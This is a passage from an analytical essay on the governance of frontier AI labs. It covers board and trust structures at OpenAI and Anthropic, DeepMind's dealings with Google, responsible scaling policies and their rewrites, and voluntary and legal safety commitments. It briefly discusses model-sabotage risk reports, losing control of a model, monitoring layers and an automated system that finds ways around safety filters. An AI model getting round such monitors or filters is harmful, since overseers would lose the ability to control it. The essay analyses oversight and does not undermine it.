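The directors also lost the support of the insiders whose evidence they had relied on. Fortune (2026) reported texts from the days of the crisis in which Altman asked Murati whether things were going well or badly and she replied, "Sam this is very bad". An executive may sincerely want the chief executive gone but not want the consequences. A board that depends on such people needs to find out beforehand what they will do after the firing. It also needs a permanent successor ready, to avoid what happened at OpenAI, which had three chief executives in five days.

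A smaller step might have gone better. Directors who delay a model by a month, or demand direct access to the safety researchers, do not put everyone's shares at risk. Nobody knows whether OpenAI's staff would have accepted such a step from the 2023 board, because the board's first public use of its power was the most drastic one available.

### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

In December 2024 OpenAI's managers proposed that the charity give up control of the business in return for shares. Investors wanted the change, and SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, made part of a huge investment depend on a restructuring. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control.

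The recapitalisation of October 2025 turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent. By 2026 its stake had fallen to 22.5 percent, compared with 23.3 percent for Microsoft and 54.2 percent for employees and other investors. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors under special rights that don't depend on the size of its stake.

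The attorneys general attached conditions before agreeing not to oppose the plan. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation can ordinarily trade the two off. The Foundation must also keep its Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk rules would allow the release. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and receive the same information as its directors.

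On paper, this repairs some of what went wrong in 2023. Kolter doesn't have to wait for Altman to tell him about a launch, and he can stop one without firing anyone. The committee is also more independent than when OpenAI created it in May 2024, because Altman, who was then a member, left it that September.

The Foundation's board, which sits above the committee, is much less separate from the company. When the new structure began, Altman and every other Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and Taylor chaired both. A Foundation director who thought the company's board had been careless would usually be criticising their own work. The Foundation's wealth is also mostly shares in the company it supervises. It holds 22.5 percent, so a decision that cut OpenAI's value by $100 billion would cost the Foundation $22.5 billion it could have spent on charitable work.

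There appears to be no public case of the committee stopping or delaying anything. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to wait until safeguards were ready, but declined to say whether it ever had, because its proceedings were confidential. Public explanations for the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra attributed the delay to managers and researchers, so the committee's role is unclear. It may have pushed for the delay privately or agreed with what managers already wanted.

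### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI before the crisis, designed a different structure. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and elect members of its board. Anthropic created a special class of stock for the trust, Class T, when it closed an investment round in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original timetable, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and then three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones.

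The board has since grown to seven seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026. The trust first used that right in full in April, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Weeks later, one of its earlier appointees, the software executive Jay Kreps, resigned.

His empty seat left the board evenly divided between directors elected by the trust and directors elected by other shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, lists three of each in early October, with Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, in the second group. As chief executive, Amodei had the deciding vote in a tie, so for at least four months he could have settled any matter on which the trust's directors voted together against the others.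 The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

Published accounts seem to conflict on how much the trust can do directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can block important company decisions under undisclosed terms. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to the company's share-sale filing. Both can be true if the trust acts through the directors it picks. As loops explains, the company must warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the trust time to ask those directors to object.

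The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. The chair is Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in the summer of 2026; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October. One of the five places was still empty when the company sold its shares. None of the four has made a career in AI safety, although the first group of trustees included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

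If that is right, the trust may have the power to overrule Amodei but be no more worried about catastrophe than he is. A board's power makes a lab more careful only if its members are more careful than the chief executive, or at least under less pressure to compete. Trustees who own no shares are under less of that pressure than most directors.

The trustees are not completely separate from the company, however. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). When he joined the trust, Anthropic said the trust's job was to select directors and advise the company's leaders. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with those leaders. But if trustees can expect senior jobs at the company, a rule against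 holding its shares protects their independence less than it seems to.

### What the share listing changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Investors in most listed companies can vote out directors who sacrifice profits, and Anthropic took elaborate steps to prevent this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
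|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

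The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose those by themselves. They vote their special share as a group, so a single worried founder needs three of the other six to agree. If no majority forms, the share follows the public's votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A serious split among the founders over safety could therefore leave the decision to ordinary investors. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

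The trust keeps its four seats on the seven-seat board, but Zinner notes that one of them requires additional approval, so the trust can fill only three on its own.

Stockholders have more than one way to change the trust. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described a failsafe that would let a large enough majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. In October, loops found no such override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz reads the new filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had earlier described the employees' stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

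In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive and his staff defeated the board by threatening to leave. On Mowshowitz's reading, a similar alliance at Anthropic could defeat the trust in a vote. There is a reasonable case for allowing this, because trustees who appoint one another need some check, and employees who came for the mission may defend it better than outsiders would. But it makes the trust weakest against leaders who have the staff's confidence, and those leaders might also find it easiest to persuade everyone to take a risk.

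Anthropic's management also has a role in appointments. Because the trust controls a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trustees must notify the same committee before they appoint a new trustee. Both members of the board's safety and risk committee in October were directors elected by the trust.

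All this leaves ordinary investors with few ways to force the company to speed up. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the stock and Google owns 13.4 percent, but neither has a general vote. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026) quotes the company's warning to buyers of its stock that its decisions "may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests". That warning makes it harder for them to complain later that they were misled. Delaware law lets stockholders with a large enough holding sue if directors ignore the public purpose, but it gives no such right to the public that the purpose is supposed to protect.

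Investors can still apply pressure through money. Anthropic has signed contracts worth roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and Zinner puts the part due within a year at $70.7 billion. The company kept about $117 billion from its share sales, which would cover the first year's payments and leave about $46 billion. But the $117 billion is only 13 percent of the total. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or further share sales, all of which depend on having models that people want to buy. If the board voted for a long pause, the company would still owe the contract payments. Employees, whose support the board most needs, are paid partly in stock and will also watch a share price that any pause might lower.

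### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Google DeepMind shows how little a lab's leaders can do when another company owns it outright. DeepMind's founders sold the London start-up to Google in 2014, and Google promised an ethics board as part of the deal. It never publicly named the board's members. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence, including a structure like a non-profit's, arguing that a single corporation should not control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

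DeepMind had little bargaining power. It was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and in 2019 its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. A subsidiary's board cannot protect it from an owner who can replace the directors. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the computers, the models and most of the staff. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, in charge of the combined laboratory. He gained more staff and more influence over Google's plans, but he did not gain an independent body, outside Google's chain of command, that could back him in a dispute about safety.

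Google also owns a large part of Anthropic but has no general vote there. The difference is that Anthropic's founders settled the terms while several investors were competing to fund them, whereas DeepMind's founders asked for most of their independence after they had sold the company to Google.

The share listing of SpaceX, which owns the frontier lab xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands, according to Ya Libnan, so a worried director there would be trying to overrule the person who controls the board.

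### Do such structures bind anyone?

These arrangements may hold only until somebody powerful objects. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, then reinstated him within five days under pressure from his staff and Microsoft. Google, which owns DeepMind, refused its request for independence. Anthropic's trust has not publicly opposed the founders, so it is unclear what would happen if it did.

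The fight over OpenAI's restructuring is the best evidence on the other side. Managers and major investors wanted the charity to give up control, but they had to change the plan even though they had far more money than anyone who objected. The attorneys general could take OpenAI to court, they did not own its shares, and its researchers could not threaten them by moving to Microsoft. The charity's legal rights survived because officials outside the company could enforce them. That protected the structure, but the people running the Foundation have yet to show that they will use it.

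Defenders of boards make a subtler reply: a good board seldom has to overrule anyone, because managers drop plans that they expect it to reject. Some arithmetic shows when this could work. Suppose a risky release is worth G to the chief executive, and an attempt that the board blocks costs the chief executive C, perhaps in reputation or a lost job. If the chance of being blocked is p, the attempt is worthwhile only when

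(1 − p) × G > p × C

which means when p is below G/(G + C). If being blocked costs twice what the release would gain, the threshold is one in three. A board more likely than that to refuse would deter the attempt, and outsiders would never see a refusal.

The same calculation shows how deterrence fails. Suppose the board would block half of the risky releases it heard about, but managers told it about only half of them. Then p is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is below one in three, so the chief executive goes ahead. Someone who expects an objection can change the plan or keep it quiet, and Toner complained that the board was not told about the ChatGPT launch in advance. Deterrence also weakens when a board loses in public. After November 2023, a chief executive had reason to think that a dismissal might be reversed within a week. If that cut C to half of G, the board's chance of refusing would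 have to be two in three to have the same effect.

The claim that managers anticipate the board's objections is also a convenient defence, since a powerful board and a powerless one can both go years without a visible veto. OpenAI's retreat in May 2025 is a documented example of managers changing course before anyone forced them to, but they were anticipating attorneys general, not a board. Showing the same for a board would require a draft or minutes in which managers altered a plan because of what they expected the directors to say. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of an annual series, includes a closing commentary by the trust, which would be a natural place to publish such evidence. OpenAI's committee could report how many releases it had delayed each year without revealing anything about the models.

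## Promises made in advance and whether companies keep them

Boards and trusts usually have to decide what to do about a dangerous model when customers, investors and staff are already waiting for it. A leader who expects that pressure can publish rules in advance for what the company will do if its models become dangerous. The usual comparison is with Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they could hear the Sirens.

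In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, one company's caution does little good unless its rival expects it to last. A promise that would hurt the company to break gives the rival reason to expect this. Such a promise also helps people inside the company. A safety researcher who wants to delay a launch can point to a rule that the chief executive approved before anyone knew which launch it would delay.

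How long such a promise holds depends on what it costs to keep. Suppose that each week of delay costs the company w, and that being seen to break its word would cost it B in lost recruits, customers and trust. A company that considers only its own interests keeps a promise to delay for d weeks as long as

w × d < B

If B is $1 billion and a week's delay costs $20 million, the promise holds for up to 50 weeks, but only two once the company has grown enough that a week's delay costs $500 million. A sincere leader would also count the disaster averted, but rivals cannot tell whether a leader is sincere, so they have to judge the promise by a calculation like this one. B may also grow with the company, but if it grows more slowly than w, a promise made early will fail just when the models have become powerful enough for it to matter.

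### From a threshold to a safeguard

The main promises of this kind are frontier safety policies, a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Such a policy starts with a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon. If tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, the company must add safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or better protection for its weights. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company is supposed to hold the model back until they are.

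OpenAI's policy, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability. If a model has "Critical" capability, the policy requires them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to tell when a model has crossed one. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable successors. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the threshold is reached if models become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

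Doubling the speed of progress squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it, because gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double speed, two such years of progress fit into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

No single test can measure this, so Anthropic has to compare the recent pace of progress with an estimate of what the pace would have been without AI's help. The July version also excludes cases where progress stays level only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. The company's specialists set out their assessment in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it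 if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

For a model past this threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical development work, run ambitious security projects, examine the model's alignment and publish the results with an outside review. It recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry, which it does not promise to meet alone. Under that standard, every developer should make a strong argument that neither state-backed thieves nor its own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe.

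The company does promise to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

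This leaves out the most likely case, a close race with at least one careless rival, in which Anthropic commits only to "strongly consider" a pause. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have a lead large enough to oblige it to wait. The other obligation no longer applies if even one competitor is careless.

Shortly before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Techkoll adds that the company's share filing had changed from saying it "may imminently meet" the threshold for greatly accelerated AI development to saying it "has met" it. Meeting the threshold did not in itself oblige Anthropic to stop. Its requirements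 included an outside review of any Risk Report on such models from which the company had cut important information. The six-week training delay that Amodei announced at the end of the month went further, but he presented it as voluntary.

### What other companies copied

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Days later, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined afterwards. They promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The policies were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Ten months later, METR counted published policies from twelve of the twenty companies.

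These dates fit Amodei's idea of a race to the top, but Anthropic's example was not the only influence. METR had proposed the idea, the British government had asked companies for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and governments organised the pledge in Seoul. Nobody has separated the effect of competition for recruits and customers from the effect of government requests.

METR's comparison gives a better idea of what the companies were willing to copy.

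| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A provision for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies included a way to change their policies, but four of them (Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI) set no conditions for halting development. Only eight of the twenty signatories of the Seoul pledge had published conditions under which they would stop developing a model. Even these counts are generous, because METR recorded whether a policy had such a clause, not how strict it was.

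### Thresholds that cost something

The best-known case of a policy taking effect came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's policy at the time required a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, so it activated ASL-3 as a precaution.

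The company added classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous help with such weapons. It also tightened security around the model's weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that the classifiers account for close to 5 percent of the total cost of running some models. Anthropic still commits to keeping protections at least this strong.

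This episode meets most of the conditions for a convincing case that a policy changed a company's behaviour. The date is known, a published rule required the safeguards, and Anthropic has kept them through eighteen months of competition despite the continuing burden. But there is no evidence of what Anthropic would have done without the policy. It might have added filters anyway, since a company has its own reasons not to help someone build a biological weapon. Still, Anthropic was not the only company to act when it could not rule out that its model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI activated similar biological safeguards under its own policy two months later.

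On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. That may well be right, but because the change came so soon before the company had to meet the standard, outsiders can't easily tell whether it improved the standard or just made it easier to meet.

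OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August 2026 is the clearer case of a policy affecting development, because the company's rules for "Critical" models apply before release. The Hugging Face incident would have given any management a reason to slow down, but OpenAI already had a written rule, so its safety staff at least did not have to invent a standard during a crisis.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

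In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its policy that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's. A footnote in Anthropic's policy had already allowed it to lower its safeguards in similar circumstances since October 2024, and Google DeepMind had described its own safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively.

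There is a reasonable argument for such a clause when the danger is misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will go to whichever model gives it, so once one capable model is available without filters, filtering another prevents less harm.

The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. Suppose one company's poorly controlled model has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a second company relaxes its controls to match. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 10 percent to 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The rival's carelessness doesn't justify nearly doubling the danger. A clause that treats both kinds of risk alike lets a company use an argument about misuse to justify relaxing its precautions against losing control of the model.

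### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic made the most important change on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its policy with version 3.0. Until then it had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, was slightly indirect: the system of safety levels "implicitly requires" a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was plainer, describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

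| Version | What Anthropic promised about stopping |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To "temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels" |
| 3.4, July 2026 | To delay if it has a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures; otherwise to "strongly consider pausing" |

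Anthropic's main reason for changing the rule was the familiar argument against stopping alone. In a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It thus openly acknowledged that competition had led it to change a safety rule that was supposed to withstand competition.

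Anthropic was also getting closer to having to act on the old rule. On 10 February, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model even though it didn't have to, and two weeks later it replaced the whole framework.

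Some people inside and outside Anthropic had taken the old promise as unconditional. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one contributor granted that the company was responsible for the impression that it was binding itself to the mast. Another replied that employees had used that comparison in conversation more than a dozen times and had insisted that outsiders should hold Anthropic to it. If that is accurate, staff were using the promise to reassure critics and quite possibly themselves. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that some observers now considered every lab's safety commitments worthless, and asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not.

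Since February, Anthropic has strengthened some of its commitments and weakened others. In April it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The company also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though this created no obligation. In July it stopped promising to show fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees. The company argued that, as it grew, some information was too sensitive to share more widely, but the change means fewer people can check whether the public version leaves out something important.

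Version 3 also introduced public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not regard as hard commitments. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The work is useful, but a company that sets goals it has moderate confidence of reaching will probably reach many of them, and none of these goals specifies when Anthropic should stop.

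Amodei has since made a broader promise outside the policy. In his November essay, he wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise makes no exception for rivals, but it also sets no threshold or test, and only Anthropic's leaders would know whether their belief had changed.

### How well companies keep their word

Some of the evidence comes from the companies. After its policy's first year, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short. One round of tests had finished three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out basic methods for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, and this can make a model seem less dangerous than it is. Anthropic judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk. In three of the four cases, it responded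 partly by changing or clarifying the rule. For instance, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

Outsiders have been better able to check the promises that companies made to the White House. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test their systems with the help of independent experts, share information about risks and invest in security, as described in Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). Nine more companies signed later.

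In August 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and used it to grade all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over 50 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

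A zero in this study means that a company disclosed nothing that earned a point. The company may have had good security and kept the details from potential thieves. The scores measure how far the public can check a promise, not exactly whether the company kept it. The study also covered only the promises on the White House's list. A company could score well while breaking another promise, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research.

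The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants much stricter limits on AI, publishes a broader scorecard in which a panel of outside experts grades the companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential disaster. The institute is not neutral. In November 2026, according to Techkoll, it published a statement condemning Anthropic's work on recursive self-improvement and calling for limits on the company's political influence. But its ranking broadly agrees with METR's counts, since the companies at the top have the fuller policies. Both show a large gap between the best companies and the rest.

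### The 2026 White House Accord

Six companies made a new set of promises on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it too, and have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this.

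*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duty.

The accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

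| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring its own minimum standards for the controls into force, and try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance |

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already promised independent testing in 2023. The dates are an improvement, because on 1 January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. Amazon and Microsoft also made the 2023 commitments but are not among the six.

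The accord is weaker in what it asks the auditors to do. As Stan points out, they have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum standards are internal and due a month after the auditors, so an auditor may end up checking a company against rules that the company has just written for itself. The four layers also don't include a capability threshold or a condition for stopping. A company could satisfy the accord completely, with working controls and an informed board, and still train a model that its older safety policy would have required it to hold back. For an insider, the accord is most useful as a reason to demand a budget and a direct line to the board before the end of January.

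### Can a company bind itself?

The people who make all these promises can also rewrite them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This process guards against one person suddenly changing their mind, but it does not help much when the whole leadership feels the same competitive pressure.

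Defenders reply that a company faces consequences when it visibly rewrites its policy. Anthropic has published every version of its policy with a list of changes, which is how critics could identify what it had given up and when. A company with no policy can lower its standards without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic got bad publicity and lost some trust, but this was not enough to make it keep the old promise, and it did not stop investors from putting $81 billion into the company nine months later. In terms of the formula, Anthropic's leaders acted as if B was smaller than what they expected to lose by pausing alone.

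The training delay in November makes this harder to judge. Anthropic had a promise to pause in place for more than two years and never paused under it. Then, nine months after dropping the promise, it delayed a model. The promise evidently wasn't necessary for restraint. But rivals could not have counted on this delay in advance, and the race model suggests that most of a promise's benefit comes from rivals being able to count on it.

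Law can deter companies from breaking a promise. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, as quoted by METR. GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary policies served as a foundation for this law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic supported SB 53, and the law may be the most lasting effect of Anthropic's first policy, because it turned a practice that one company adopted by choice into a duty for all large developers working under California law, including those that would never have copied it.

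California's SB 53 holds a company to whatever framework it has written, however weak. The company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also put its more ambitious promises in a different document. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework and addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents, so the promises California can enforce may not be the ones Anthropic's staff and critics argue about. The European Union's code of practice is a little stricter about what a framework must contain. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

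The penalties are also small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. The company in the earlier example loses $500 million for every week of delay, so it would lose as much by waiting about twenty minutes as by paying the maximum fine for one violation. The publicity and the risk of a lawsuit from the state's attorney general probably matter more than the money.

An early dispute under SB 53 was about the wording of a company's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. SB 53 gives company lawyers a new reason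 to prefer vague promises, which are easier to keep than precise ones. A safety researcher who wants a rule to hold under pressure therefore has to care about how it defines what result counts as crossing the threshold, who decides, and what the company must stop doing that day.

Amodei no longer thinks that publishing and following a policy is enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he called for mandatory testing by outsiders and for a government power to block models that present unacceptable risks. Under such a law, a company could still rewrite its own policy, but that would not let it release a blocked model.

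## Safety teams and the power to stop a release

Until a government can block a dangerous model, the company that built it decides whether to release it. The people who know most about whether a model has crossed a threshold usually work on the company's safety team. But they seldom have release authority (the formal power to approve, delay or block a model's training, internal use or release), and more often have a budget and a right to be heard.

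Chips, staff and time let a safety team find problems, and a say in release decisions lets it explain them to the people in charge. A veto lets it stop a model that those people want to release. Suppose one model in five has a serious flaw, the team finds half of these flaws in time, and management acts on half of its warnings. The company then releases a flawed model 20% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 15 percent of the time. If the team had enough resources to find every flaw, the figure would fall to 10 percent. A veto used after every warning would have the same effect, and doing both would bring the figure to zero. This calculation leaves out the harmless models that a team responsible only for safety may block.

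### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The three companies' safety documents divide the work in similar ways but give the last word to different people.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who describes the risk | Staff, in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | Company specialists, in a Risk Report | The model's developers, in a safety case |
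| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from a staff committee | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Internal councils |
| What the board does | Can review and reverse a decision | Must approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway | No separate role for the parent company's board |

OpenAI begins by running automated tests on the model. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for deeper studies, such as attacks on the model by human experts or laboratory trials run by outsiders. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also gets a report on how the model could cause severe harm and how well the planned safeguards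 work. It then recommends a release, more tests or stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's safety staff can formally advise on a release but cannot veto it. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Management appoints the safety committee's members for one-year terms, and also appoints its chair, who makes the committee's final decisions. If the committee is slow, management can decide without it, because the committee cannot "filibuster".

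The board can reverse a decision, but only if it learns about it. In the first version of the framework, from December 2023, the committee was to send its reports to management and the board at the same time. The 2025 version gives the board's safety committee "visibility into processes" and the right to ask for reports. A director who does not ask might never hear that the advisers objected. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the first version, warned that the structure had no veto points. It proposed requiring approval from the testing team, the advisers, management and the board for a potentially risky release.

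OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, contains a firmer rule. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. But it refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of who decides, and under that framework the chief executive can also accept the risk.

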